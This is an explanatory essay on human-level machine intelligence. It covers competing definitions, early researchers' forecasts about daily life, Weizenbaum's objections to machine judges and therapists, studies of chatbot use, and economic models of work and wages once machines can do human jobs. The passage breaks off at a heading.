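# Human-level machine intelligence and its projected impact on everyday life and the long-run course of civilisation

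## What the claim says and what "human level" means

A machine has human-level intelligence if it can do roughly all the intellectual work people can do. Building such a machine was the original goal of artificial intelligence (AI) research, a goal many researchers now call artificial general intelligence (AGI). Since the field's early days, people have claimed that computers at least as intelligent as humans would greatly change daily life and the future of civilisation, although nobody can tell in detail how.

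Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, has held a version of this view for decades. In *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022), he wrote that the breakthroughs leading to general-purpose AI are hard to predict but will have an enormous impact on society. He recalls in *Defining Intelligence* (Russell, 2017) that in 1994 he already thought the benefits could be enormous and mass unemployment was an obvious risk.

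The people who first made the claim worked between the 1940s and the 1970s, on computers with almost no memory. Alan Turing was the British mathematician whose theory underlies the general-purpose computer, and the statistician I. J. Good had broken codes with him during the war. Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Herbert Simon, Allen Newell, Marvin Minsky, John McCarthy and Ray Solomonoff helped to start AI in the United States, where the field got its name in 1956 (Russell and Norvig, *Artificial Intelligence*). Donald Michie led early work in Britain, and Joseph Weizenbaum, at MIT, wrote one of the first programs that could keep up a typed conversation. Other programs of the period proved theorems in logic and played board games. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) gives the storage of the computer then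 running at Manchester as about 165,000 binary digits, or about 20 kilobytes. Even so, Simon and Newell predicted in 1957, in a passage Russell quotes, that machines would "in a visible future" be able to handle the whole range of problems to which people had applied their minds.

### A condition, a size and a limit on knowledge

The claim has three parts:

- a condition: machines with human-level intelligence exist;
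- a size: their effect on daily life and civilisation is huge;
- a limit on knowledge: nobody can describe that effect in detail beforehand.

A person can accept one of these and reject another. Someone may doubt that human-level machines will ever arrive and still consistently agree that they would matter enormously if they did, because the claim is a conditional forecast, a prediction of what follows if a stated event happens. Suppose a sceptic gives such machines a 5% chance of ever existing, and a 95% chance of transforming civilisation if they do. The chance of a transformation by this route is then 0.05 × 0.95, a little under 5%. Evidence that the machines are harder to build than expected would lower the 5% but not the 95%. Disputing the 95% requires a different argument, for instance that the machines would cost too much to run, or that law and habit would keep them out of most work.

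Serious researchers have long doubted that the condition will be met. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2018) wrote that human-level performance was the goal that attracted most researchers during the field's first sixty years, and that they had nothing close to it to show. He attributed this to the difficulty of the goal, not to any lack of brilliance. He wrote that eight years ago, and a lot has happened since. On the other side, Russell asks what evidence there could be that no physically possible arrangement of atoms can outperform the human brain. That is a good reason to think such machines are possible in principle, but a much weaker reason to think that anyone will find the right arrangement.

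In getAbstract's interview *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, Russell argued that access to much greater intelligence would bring a step-change because human intelligence produced every technology and civilisation as a whole. This argument is loose, since civilisation also required land, materials and time, which more intelligence does not automatically supply.

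To illustrate the argument, Russell imagines using general-purpose AI to raise everyone on Earth to the living standard of the 88th percentile in the United States, which would take world output from $76 trillion to about $750 trillion a year. At a discount rate of 5%, a permanent gain of $674 trillion a year is worth about $13.5 quadrillion today (674 ÷ 0.05). If the technology took twenty years to phase in, the value would fall to $6.8 quadrillion. Russell sets politics and economics aside, and he concedes that firms or countries might hoard the technology and that land and raw materials could become relatively more expensive. He values the goal without estimating how likely it is to be achieved.

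The same sum helps explain how a person can be confident about the size of the impact while knowing few details. Russell fixed a living standard and left almost everything else open, including who would own the machines and what people would do all day. Similarly, in IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom expects a new era to begin with human-level machines but thinks it "hard to foretell in much detail what it might contain".

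Recent forecasts suggest that the size of the impact depends less on reaching human level than the claim implies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The institute also asked how important AI would be by 2040, using the statistician Nate Silver's scale for ranking technologies. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would match a "technology of the century" such as electricity, 24% that it would match a technology of the millennium such as agriculture, and 11% that it would be comparable to the rise of humans. Together, these give a 70% chance that AI will be at least as important as electricity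 by 2040, although the experts thought AGI itself more likely to come after that date than before. They evidently expect a good part of the impact to come from machines that fall short of human level.

### Four definitions of human level

Whether the condition is true depends on what "human level" means, and the definitions in use differ a good deal.

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss, so he replaced it with one about an imitation game. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and sends them written questions. The interrogator has to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. Turing deliberately kept the interrogator from seeing, touching or hearing the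 players so that a machine would not be at a disadvantage for lacking a human body.

Turing expected that in about fifty years a computer would play the imitation game well enough that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of giving the right answer after five minutes. The computer would have a storage capacity of 10⁹, roughly 6,000 times that of the Manchester machine. Turing offered the 70% figure as a forecast, though people often treat it as a pass mark.

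Turing also saw the game's main weakness, which is that a machine might lose because it thinks very differently from a person, just as a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by his slow arithmetic. He called this objection very strong, and replied only that we need not be troubled by it if a machine can play well. The game can therefore provide some evidence that a machine is intelligent, but very little that it isn't. In one of his sample exchanges, the player takes thirty seconds to add two five-digit numbers and gets an answer that is off by 100, as a person might.

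*If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* (Cohen, 2005) lists further complaints that the Turing test is too behavioural, too dependent on language and cut off from the physical world. Russell and Norvig describe an extended version, the total Turing test, which adds a video signal and a hatch for passing objects through, so that the machine needs vision and robotics as well as language, reasoning and learning. The test has also had problems in practice. The Loebner Prize competition ran it for years, and according to *how to test for artificial general intelligence*, a program needed to simulate human typing errors to fool the judges.

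Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, wanted to replace the game with a test based on paid work. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes his 2005 statement that real human-level AI would imply that "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay could be automated". He called this the employment test, and it includes manual work. A lecture slide in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008) lists example jobs from a catalogue of more than 1,500, including paralegal, proofreader and computer programmer, but also dishwasher, roofer's helper and home health aide.

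MIRI, a research institute concerned with advanced AI, points out in *What is AGI?* (2013) that Nilsson loosened the test. He first required programs to perform the jobs, then only to be able to automate them, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear anyway. MIRI also notes that the test is a little unfair, since no single person could pass vocational exams for a long list of occupations. Nilsson in effect answered this by arguing for a general-purpose system that starts with modest abilities and that people can teach any of thousands of jobs, much as they teach a new employee.

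Surveys of AI researchers have used a stricter standard, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Even one minor task that people still do better or more cheaply is enough to delay the date when this standard is met. Cost matters too, because a machine that does a job well at a hundred times the wage will not change much. Other forecasters have used weaker standards. FutureSearch's 2026 comparison of published forecasts requires only that machines can do "most purely cognitive labor" at better quality, speed and cost than people.

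The Forecasting Research Institute gave its 2026 panel the most exact definition of the four. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every primarily non-physical occupation, can outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. But a footnote to the same post sets a higher standard of quality and no cost limit, describing AGI as a system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

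| Definition | What the machine must do | Physical work | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing (1950) | Mislead an interrogator as often as a man does | Left out | No limit |
| Nilsson (2005) | Be capable of most paid work | Counts | No limit |
| Surveys of AI researchers | Do every task better than people | Counts | Below human cost |
| Forecasting Research Institute (2026) | Beat the 90th-percentile professional on 90% of non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation | Left out | Up to five times human cost |

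A system can meet one definition of human level and fail another. A program that does better work than lawyers and accountants but costs three times their pay could meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition while failing the survey standard because it costs more than they do. It would also fail the survey standard if it could not wash dishes, and it might fail Turing's imitation game by answering too quickly.

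The definition also affects how strong the claim is. A huge impact nearly follows from the survey definition, because employers would have a strong reason to use machines everywhere if they did everything better and for less money. Turing's definition requires only good conversation, so the claim that such machines would change civilisation needs a separate argument.

### Why there may be no single moment of parity

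Russell has a more basic objection to all talk of a human level, which is that machine intelligence does not lie on one scale. In his example, a search engine has an excellent memory but no ability to plan, and the reverse is true of a chess program. He concludes that there will be no single moment at which AI "exceeds human intelligence". Because computers have such speed and memory, machines that are competent in every branch of thought will almost certainly be far ahead of people in many of them, and a direct comparison will mean little.

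The history of chess supports his view. MIRI quotes Newell and his co-authors, who wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached "the core of human intellectual endeavor", though they added that some special trick might be enough to play chess well. In 1976 Good still thought that a program of grandmaster strength would bring machines very close to ultra-intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but Adams and colleagues observe that it could not apply that skill to any other kind of problem unless people substantially reprogrammed it.

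The definitions still have some use despite Russell's point. Whether a machine has met the Forecasting Research Institute's standard in every occupation is a factual question, and we could perhaps date when it happened. But that would be the date when machines met the standard in the last occupation, perhaps years after they had overtaken people in most of the others. Much of the effect on daily life could come between those two points.

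### What machines could do in 2026

Measurements from 2026 show the same unevenness. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's work, that the model completes at a given success rate. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on April 20, 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. On May 8 METR added a preview of Mythos, a model from the company Anthropic, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The jump within three weeks reflects the date of METR's update, not the speed of progress. The result still surprised people, as the median forecast for the end of the year had been 3 hours among the public and 3.4 hours among experts.

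At an 80% success rate, one attempt in five fails. The tasks also all involve software, so the result covers only a narrow part of what any of the four definitions requires. Physical work is the clearest weakness. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by a careers charity, describes robotics as lagging and suggests that a definition that includes it could be harder to meet than one limited to remote office work or help with research. Physical skill doesn't matter under Turing's or the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, but Nilsson's list counts the dishwasher and the roofer's helper as much as the programmer.

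## What early researchers expected for daily life

Several early forecasts about daily life concerned machines well short of human level. J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who moved into computing, thought machines might eventually outdo the brain in most of what it does. But he expected people and computers to make the main intellectual advances together for a long time before that. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) describes how they would divide the work.

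Licklider based the division on a study of himself. In the spring and summer of 1957 he recorded what he did during working hours, and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, but no two experimenters had used the same measure of noise. He spent several hours calculating to make the results comparable, and then saw what he needed to know within seconds. He also admitted that he often chose problems by how much clerical work they would take. Licklider knew that one person is a tiny sample, but anyone who has prepared data for analysis will probably recognise the pattern.

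In Licklider's scheme, people would set the goals, form hypotheses, judge the results and deal with rare situations that no programmer had foreseen. Computers would turn the hypotheses into models, test them against data, plot the graphs and do the other routine work between decisions. He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", so he didn't assume the arrangement would be permanent.

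Licklider was even less precise about dates. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, although Licklider added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, counts this among the more conservative statements of the period. On Licklider's schedule, the partnership would have started in about 1965. It has now run for some sixty years, which is four times his main estimate but well inside his range. A range that wide is hard to get wrong, and his real forecast was that the partnership would come first and independent machines later.

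Licklider also expected that within 10 or 15 years a "thinking center" would combine a library with a shared computer, and that people would reach a network of such centres over leased lines. Users would have to share a large computer because it was too fast and too expensive to sit idle while one person thought. The network looks much like the internet, but he was wrong about what it would hold. He thought storing any appreciable part of the technical literature would cost billions of dollars, so he expected paper books to remain important and hoped computers would speed up finding and delivering them.

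### McCarthy's home terminal

John McCarthy proposed bringing the shared computer into the home in a 1970 conference talk in Bordeaux, printed as McCarthy (1972). Each home would have a keyboard and a screen that could show pages of print and pictures. *The Home Information Terminal* (McCarthy, 1973) describes using the telephone system to connect this equipment to a shared computer with access to all books, magazines and newspapers, as well as catalogues and airline schedules. McCarthy did not claim to have invented the idea. A draft grant application from the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (1973), which requests three years of funding to develop home terminals, traces part of it to Vannevar Bush's essay "As We May Think" and part to science fiction.

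In the abstract of a later version of his paper, McCarthy (1987) argued that the real computer revolution had not happened yet because people did not use computers in their daily lives. *Home Terminals Revisited* (McCarthy, 1987) reviewed his predictions. He had been right that computers could be widely used at home, and that people would want them mainly for communication and information rather than calculation. When he annotated the original paper about thirty years after giving it, he claimed "quite a few prophet points".

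In 2026 a phone gives access to nearly everything on his list, although readers still have to pay for many books because of copyright. He expected homes to have terminals, but for decades most had full computers instead. A person who types to a chatbot running in a distant data centre is using something close to his design.

McCarthy's forecast also fits the view that machines short of human level can bring about much of the change. People were already shopping, booking travel and reading the news on screens before any computer could hold a decent conversation.

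### The 1973 study of hypothetical products

Oscar Firschein and Martin Fischler of the aerospace company Lockheed, and Stephen Coles and Jay Tenenbaum of the Stanford Research Institute, tried to forecast intelligent machines product by product. In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973), they judged that machines were still far from the complexity of human thought, but they wanted to know how less capable machines might affect society in the meantime. They divided the field into research areas, devised products that could come out of each, and asked other people to assess them.

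*Intelligent machines are on the way* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1974) describes a role play at a workshop in San Francisco, where engineers were the first to assess a list of 21 possible products. They acted as consultants to an imaginary firm, International Artificial Intelligence Products, which had hired some of the best researchers and had to choose its first products from the list. The engineers had to consider whether each product was feasible, how the firm might sell it and what it would do to society. They agreed that thirteen were feasible and likely to be available within 15 years, by about 1988. One of the thirteen was a machine that would use an animal's brain and visual system.

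The second group was 41 AI experts, who took part in a Delphi study. In this method, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see how the group answered, and can then revise their answers. Gordon and Helmer (1964) had used it at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*. The study of AI experts had three rounds and took each expert about five hours. For each product, the experts estimated when a prototype and a commercial version would appear, and judged whether the product's possible uses and effects were likely and desirable. The 1973 paper also reprinted a 1972 poll on when machines would reach human level.

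Firschein and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in their method. Some experts disagreed with the approach and answered half-heartedly. The experts also rated their own expertise, and most ratings clustered around "moderately expert" because real experts tended to underrate themselves and novices tended to overrate themselves. This made it hard to give more weight to the people who knew most, although the team tried to correct for it.

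The table below compares seven of the products with what exists in 2026.

| Product as the study described it | Prototype expected | What exists in 2026 | How near it comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking typewriter: types normal speech as accurately as a human typist | Mid-1980s | Dictation on ordinary phones and computers | Matches for clear speech |
| Voice order taker: answers spoken questions about goods and makes up orders | About 1980 | Voice ordering by phone and smart speaker | Mostly matches, though noise and unusual requests cause errors |
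| Identification system: recognises people by face, voice or fingerprint | Late 1970s | Phones that unlock by face or fingerprint, passport gates | Matches |
| Automatic diagnostician: diagnoses from tests and the patient's answers | About 1980 | Chatbots that suggest diagnoses, software that reads scans | Partly matches; doctors still make most diagnoses |
| Robot tutor: teaches at nearly the level of a human teacher, using the student's spoken answers and bodily signals | Early 1980s | Chatbots that explain, ask questions and mark work | Close in conversation, but most tutors ignore bodily signals |
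| Universal game player: plays from novice to master level and learns new games as a person would | 1980 | Programs that beat the best people at chess and Go | Far stronger than expected, but less teachable |
| Artificial organs: replace hearts, livers and lungs | Mid-1980s | Pacemakers, and artificial hearts mainly for patients awaiting a transplant | Far off for livers and lungs |

The experts predicted the products much more accurately than the dates. In 1973 a machine could reliably transcribe only about 50 to 100 words, and the speaker had to say them one at a time. The experts expected a prototype that could handle normal speech in about twelve years. In 2016 Microsoft researchers reported that their system made no more errors than professional transcribers on recorded telephone conversations. By that measure, the prototype took about 43 years.

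A magazine forecast from the same period missed by a similar factor. In 1964 the *Fortune* writer Gilbert Burck expected that in "twenty years or so" computers would mass-produce popular songs more cheaply than human songwriters. Kahn (2024), in *Researchers in 1964 were already warning about the risks of AI*, puts the error at a factor of three or more. Two cases are too few to justify using three as a general correction for AI forecasts.

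Firschein and colleagues already knew most of the reasons the products might be late. They knew that people tend to overestimate what is possible soon and underestimate what is possible later. One critic they contacted compared AI researchers to a man who climbs a tree and believes he has made progress toward reaching the moon. Firschein's group also described several unsolved problems in detail. For example, theorem-proving programs slowed down as people gave them more facts, because the programs could not filter out the irrelevant ones.

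Language was an especially hard problem. Early researchers gave the example of a remark about a car running over a toy in a driveway. The speaker complains that it was the listener's fault, that it should have been somewhere else, and that it needed repaving afterwards. The first "it" refers to the accident, the second to the toy and the third to the driveway. A listener can work this out only by knowing that people leave toys lying about and that workers repave driveways but not toys. The talking typewriter also depended on understanding meaning, since a computer often needs to know what a speaker means before it can tell where one word ends and the next begins. The tutor depended on progress in language too. Slow progress on language could therefore delay several products at once, so the predicted dates were less independent than they look in a list.

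The study's forecasts of social effects are harder to judge. The experts thought talking typewriters might displace secretaries or change their role, and that order takers could alter shopping habits. They feared that governments would use identification systems to monitor individuals. This fear was justified, since police forces in several countries now scan crowds for wanted faces. The study also suggested that automatic diagnosis might extend lives enough to increase population pressure, but there is little sign of that.

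Some of the broader worries that Firschein and colleagues raised are still current. They wrote that machines might supply conversation, companionship and "even physical gratification", and that people might then have less contact with each other. They also worried that fewer people would make the decisions, and asked who should decide whether a machine's way of making judgements was antisocial. They proposed a review board like those in medicine, with AI researchers and legal and political advisers as members. It could recommend laws and set safety standards for robots that move around among people.

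### Weizenbaum's objection

Joseph Weizenbaum thought that people should never let machines make certain judgements. He came to this view partly through ELIZA, the conversation program he published in 1966. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist by picking out key words and turning the user's sentences back into questions. ELIZA did not understand what anyone typed, yet Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. It disturbed him even more that some psychiatrists thought such programs could develop into automatic therapy.

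Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, a history of the 1970s debate, summarises Weizenbaum's 1972 paper. He reports Weizenbaum's complaint that the typical essay on computers and society relied on computer scientists to protect the public from harm. Weizenbaum wanted people to consider the side effects of computing, including its effect on how human beings see themselves, and to look for "human answers" to human questions.

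In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum argued that machines should not do some tasks even if they can. His main examples were judging and psychotherapy. Both require respect for another person and an understanding that comes from living a human life, and a machine has not lived one. Weizenbaum concluded that it would be wrong to hand over the work even if the machine produced the same verdicts or advice. The psychologist Richard Gregory had taken a related position in 1971. According to Powell, Gregory used the example of a machine judge to argue that nobody could settle the question by measuring outcomes, because it was a moral one.

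McCarthy replied in a hostile review, *An Unreasonable Book* (1976). He argued that using computer programs as psychotherapists would be moral if it cured people, though he thought computer science was not yet capable of this. As for judges, he argued that people could eventually tell a computer anything that one person can reliably teach another. Donald Michie took Weizenbaum seriously enough to circulate the 1972 paper before a meeting he organised that year on the social implications of machine intelligence, but he preferred to approach the subject through forecasting. According to Powell, Michie asked colleagues whether intelligent machines would enrich human intellectual and cultural life, cause it to atrophy or leave it unaffected.

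McCarthy and Weizenbaum disagreed about what computers should do as well as what they could do. For McCarthy, whether a program should treat patients depended on whether it worked, so a good enough trial could settle the question. Weizenbaum would have objected whatever the trial showed. His objection is most convincing when a human relationship is part of what someone wants, as with a friend or perhaps a therapist, and weaker when they mainly need a result and have no person to turn to.

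*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) bears on McCarthy's condition. The trial included 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at risk of an eating disorder. About half used a chatbot called Therabot for four weeks, while the others went on a waiting list. Among people with depression, scores on a 27-point depression scale fell by an average of about 6.1 points for those who used the chatbot and 2.6 points for those who waited. The difference is substantial, but a waiting list is a weak comparison, and staff monitored the conversations for safety. The trial suggests that a chatbot can be better than nothing, but it did not test how a chatbot compares with a human therapist.

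Weizenbaum also worried about what the machines would do to their users, which researchers can study more directly. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two kinds of voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day tended to be lonelier, depend on it more emotionally and socialise less with other people. However, participants chose how much to use it, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The result is therefore consistent with Weizenbaum's worry but does not confirm it.

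Court practice has stayed fairly close to his view. Some American judges see a computer-generated score of how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed the use of these scores in sentencing, as long as they did not determine the sentence. This rule keeps the judge formally in charge, but a busy judge may still come to rely on the score. Burck had warned in 1964 that computers would "beguile" people into giving up important decisions, including moral ones.

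### What people use AI for

The best evidence on personal use comes from *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), in which Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used software to classify a large sample of messages without any person reading them. By July 2025, ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, roughly 10% of the world's adults. They sent 18 billion messages a week, or fewer than four a day per user. Nearly half of adults' messages came from people under 26. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later.

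People used ChatGPT for practical guidance, information or help with writing in nearly 80% of conversations. Tutoring and teaching accounted for about 10% of messages, so the robot tutor is one of the 1973 products that people have most clearly taken up. Only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, though that is still about 340 million of the 18 billion sent each week. ChatGPT is not mainly a companion, and people who want an artificial friend often use other products, which the study did not cover. The study also left out business accounts, and several OpenAI employees helped write it.

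Licklider's division of labour is still visible in these messages. About 49% of them asked for information or advice, and 40% asked the chatbot to produce something, such as a draft or code. Either way, the person usually sets the goal and judges the answer. But people now also often ask the chatbot for the ideas and first hypotheses that Licklider had reserved for humans, so its role extends beyond clerical work.

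### Wide use and large effect

Wide use does not by itself show a large effect, because someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe might otherwise have found one with a search engine. To measure the effect, researchers have to compare people who use a system with similar people who don't.

For tutors, such comparisons have given mixed results. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 194 physics students at Harvard. Each student learned one topic at home from an AI tutor and another in a class built around active problem-solving. The median learning gain with the tutor was more than twice the gain in class, and students typically spent less time on the lesson. The AI tutor is close to the robot tutor described in the 1973 study. But the instructors had written step-by-step solutions for it to work from, and the experiment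 covered only two topics. Students also took the tests soon after the lessons, so the results don't show how much they would remember a year later.

A less careful design can do harm. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse in an exam where nobody had a chatbot, apparently because they had been copying answers. Students whose chatbot gave hints prepared by teachers did 127% better in practice, and about as well in the exam as students who had practised without AI.

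The gap between what a system can do and what people get from it is even wider in diagnosis. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what they should do. When given the same descriptions directly, the language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the models for help did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was no better than a control group who used whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine. Much of the trouble lay in the conversation, since people left out important symptoms and often failed to pick the right condition even when the model had mentioned it. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may help users give better answers.

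## Work, wages and output when machines can do human jobs

In 1960 Herbert Simon forecast that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". No such machines existed by 1980, so people still quote the forecast as an example of early hype. Muehlhauser, who tracked down the original passage, points out that Simon went on to explain why people would keep working anyway. Simon treated what machines would be able to do and how employers would use them as separate questions.

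To predict that use, Simon relied on comparative advantage, the principle that work goes to whoever gives up least by doing it, even if another party is better at everything. He expected people to keep their greatest advantage in handling rough surroundings, as in some manual jobs and driving earth-moving equipment. He expected the same for some problems that nobody had reduced to a procedure, and for services in which people need to meet face to face. Within organisations, people would do somewhat less of the daily work and somewhat more maintenance of the system that did it.

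*Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) examines the essay that contains the forecast. The essay's editors had asked Simon whether machines would manage the corporation, and he answered for the year 1985. He expected machines to match the brain's problem-solving within about a decade, but thought replacing the eyes, hands and legs was much further off. His dates were wrong by decades, but the order looks right so far. Language models now write working programs, while robots still struggle to tidy an unfamiliar kitchen. *How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands* (2018) calls the essay "remarkably prescient"; its authors came across it after largely finishing their own work on the subject.

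Simon also saw that people's advantage in rough surroundings might not last. An engineer can make a machine flexible enough for its environment, or simplify the environment until an inflexible machine can cope. Langlois gives the example of crossing the American continent. Early explorers walked and climbed, but railway companies later laid tracks so that locomotives, which can't climb over obstacles, could cross it faster. Similarly, flat floors and barcoded shelves let warehouses use robots that couldn't find their way around an ordinary shop. People therefore keep these jobs only while changing the surroundings costs more than paying them.

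Langlois expected people to keep an advantage in judgement and in dealing with surprises, because it would still make economic sense to build narrow machines. The assumption about narrow machines has held up less well. Companies now sell a single language model for tutoring, programming and drafting contracts, since training one general model for everyone can be cheaper than building a separate machine for each job.

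### Comparative advantage with numbers

Simon illustrated the principle with bookkeepers and stenographers. If computers were a thousand times faster than people at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster at taking dictation, firms would employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers. Similarly, computers might make investment decisions while executives listened to employees' grievances, even if computers were better at both.

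A small example shows why this makes sense. Suppose a firm has two kinds of work, checking accounts and repairing equipment.

| | Accounts checked in an hour | Repairs made in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One machine | 100 | 10 |
| One person | 1 | 1 |

A firm has 10 hours of machine time and 100 hours of human time. It needs 100 repairs and wants as many accounts checked as possible. If the machines make the repairs, that takes all their time, and the people check 100 accounts. If the people make the repairs, the machines can check 1,000 accounts. The firm therefore gives the repairs to people, although machines are ten times faster at them.

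The machine's rental price also limits what a worker in this example can earn. If the machine costs $200 an hour to rent, each repair it makes costs $20, so the firm will pay a person up to $20 an hour to make repairs. It would pay the same person no more than $2 an hour to check accounts. So far, comparative advantage helps workers, who can earn ten times as much by doing the job in which the machine's lead over them is smaller.

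But firms can build more machines and copy the software at almost no cost. Suppose they keep adding machines until the rent falls to $10 an hour, which just covers chips, electricity and upkeep. A repair by machine now costs $1, so nobody will pay a person more than $1 for the hour it takes to make one. People still have a comparative advantage in repairs, since the speeds in the table haven't changed. But a worker who needs $15 an hour to live on could no longer live on this job once the rent fell below $150 an hour.

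The principle can be used to work out who should do which work, but it doesn't ensure that anyone can live on the pay. Simon's forecast that people would have jobs could therefore come true even if their wages collapsed. How bad this would be depends on prices, since machines that make repairs for $1 might also make food and clothes very cheap. Housing would be harder to make cheap, because it needs land, and machines can't make much more land.

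### What sets the wage when machines can do everything

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, derives a similar ceiling on wages for a whole economy in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He assumes that computers with enough computing power (compute) can do every kind of work, and that the supply of compute keeps growing. Suppose replacing an hour of someone's work takes α units of compute, and each unit could otherwise produce A units of output. In the long run, the hourly wage can't stay above A × α, because employers would save money by using compute instead. The wage also stays above zero, because compute used to replace a worker can't be used for anything else.

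Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. An economy needs more and more bottleneck work to keep growing without the price of that work rising out of control. His possible examples include producing energy, feeding people, logistics and science. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount while everything else grows. He suggests this may include arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics.

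He finds that machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, or at least some of every type, even where people have a comparative advantage. Suppose machines produced all the energy and people made all the deliveries. The supply of compute grows every year but the number of people doesn't, so energy would become plentiful while deliveries stayed scarce. At some point it would become profitable to use compute for deliveries too. This doesn't contradict the economist David Ricardo, who first set out comparative advantage, because his example requires only one of the two sides to specialise. When one side is very large, it makes both goods and its costs determine the prices.

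Some supplementary work may stay entirely human. Fortune (2026) reported this as an argument that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough, and quoted Restrepo's more cautious statement that much of today's work "may never be automated". In Restrepo's model, firms leave these jobs to people because so many people are available to do them that wages are lower than the cost of the compute that would replace them.

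Restrepo does not exempt face-to-face services from automation either. He asks whether someone would insist on a human therapist if a system as good as the world's best therapists were always available and knew them perfectly. He thinks enough compute can make up for a missing human touch, so he treats such work as expensive to automate but not impossible. Weizenbaum would have rejected the comparison, since he thought some work should stay with people even when a machine gets the same results. If enough customers or voters agreed with him, the wages of therapists and judges would no longer depend on the price of compute.

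Restrepo expects average wages to be higher after AGI than before it, but to stop rising with output, so that labour's share of income falls towards zero. For example, if total wages stayed at 60 while output rose from 100 to 10,000, labour's share would fall from 60% to 0.6%.

This could take a long time to happen. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. On those figures, the brains of 8 billion people have between 80,000 and 8 million times the capacity of all computers. If compute doubled every year, computers would catch up in roughly 16 to 23 years. The wait could be a good deal shorter, because his estimate of computing capacity is a few years old and companies have built many data centres since. Replacing a worker may also take much less compute than running a brain, as it does for arithmetic. Restrepo's results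 describe where the economy ends up, but not when it gets there.

### Nilsson's welcome for unemployment

In *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income*, Nils Nilsson (1984) expected AI to drastically reduce the need for human toil. He argued that people should welcome this, not try to prevent it, because most of them would rather spend their time on something other than their jobs. He thought so many feared it because most people depend on a job for their income, and many also depend on it to feel useful.

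The economic reason is more serious if Restrepo is right. Most households now get their share of what the economy produces through wages. In the example above, wages would make up only 60 of the 10,000 units produced, and the rest would go to the computers' owners. People without savings would need a share of the ownership or payments from the state. Higher output would not automatically bring either, so Nilsson's happy outcome depends on a political decision as well as on the machines.

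Nilsson's claim about what people prefer is harder to test, because hardly anyone has been offered a full income without work. Lottery winners provide a little evidence. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (2017), Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues found that Swedish winners cut their yearly earnings by only about 1% of the prize. Someone who won $100,000 would earn roughly $1,000 less a year. Most prizes are too small to retire on, so this doesn't refute his claim, but it suggests that people with some extra money tend to keep their jobs.

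### What Russell's $13.5 quadrillion assumes

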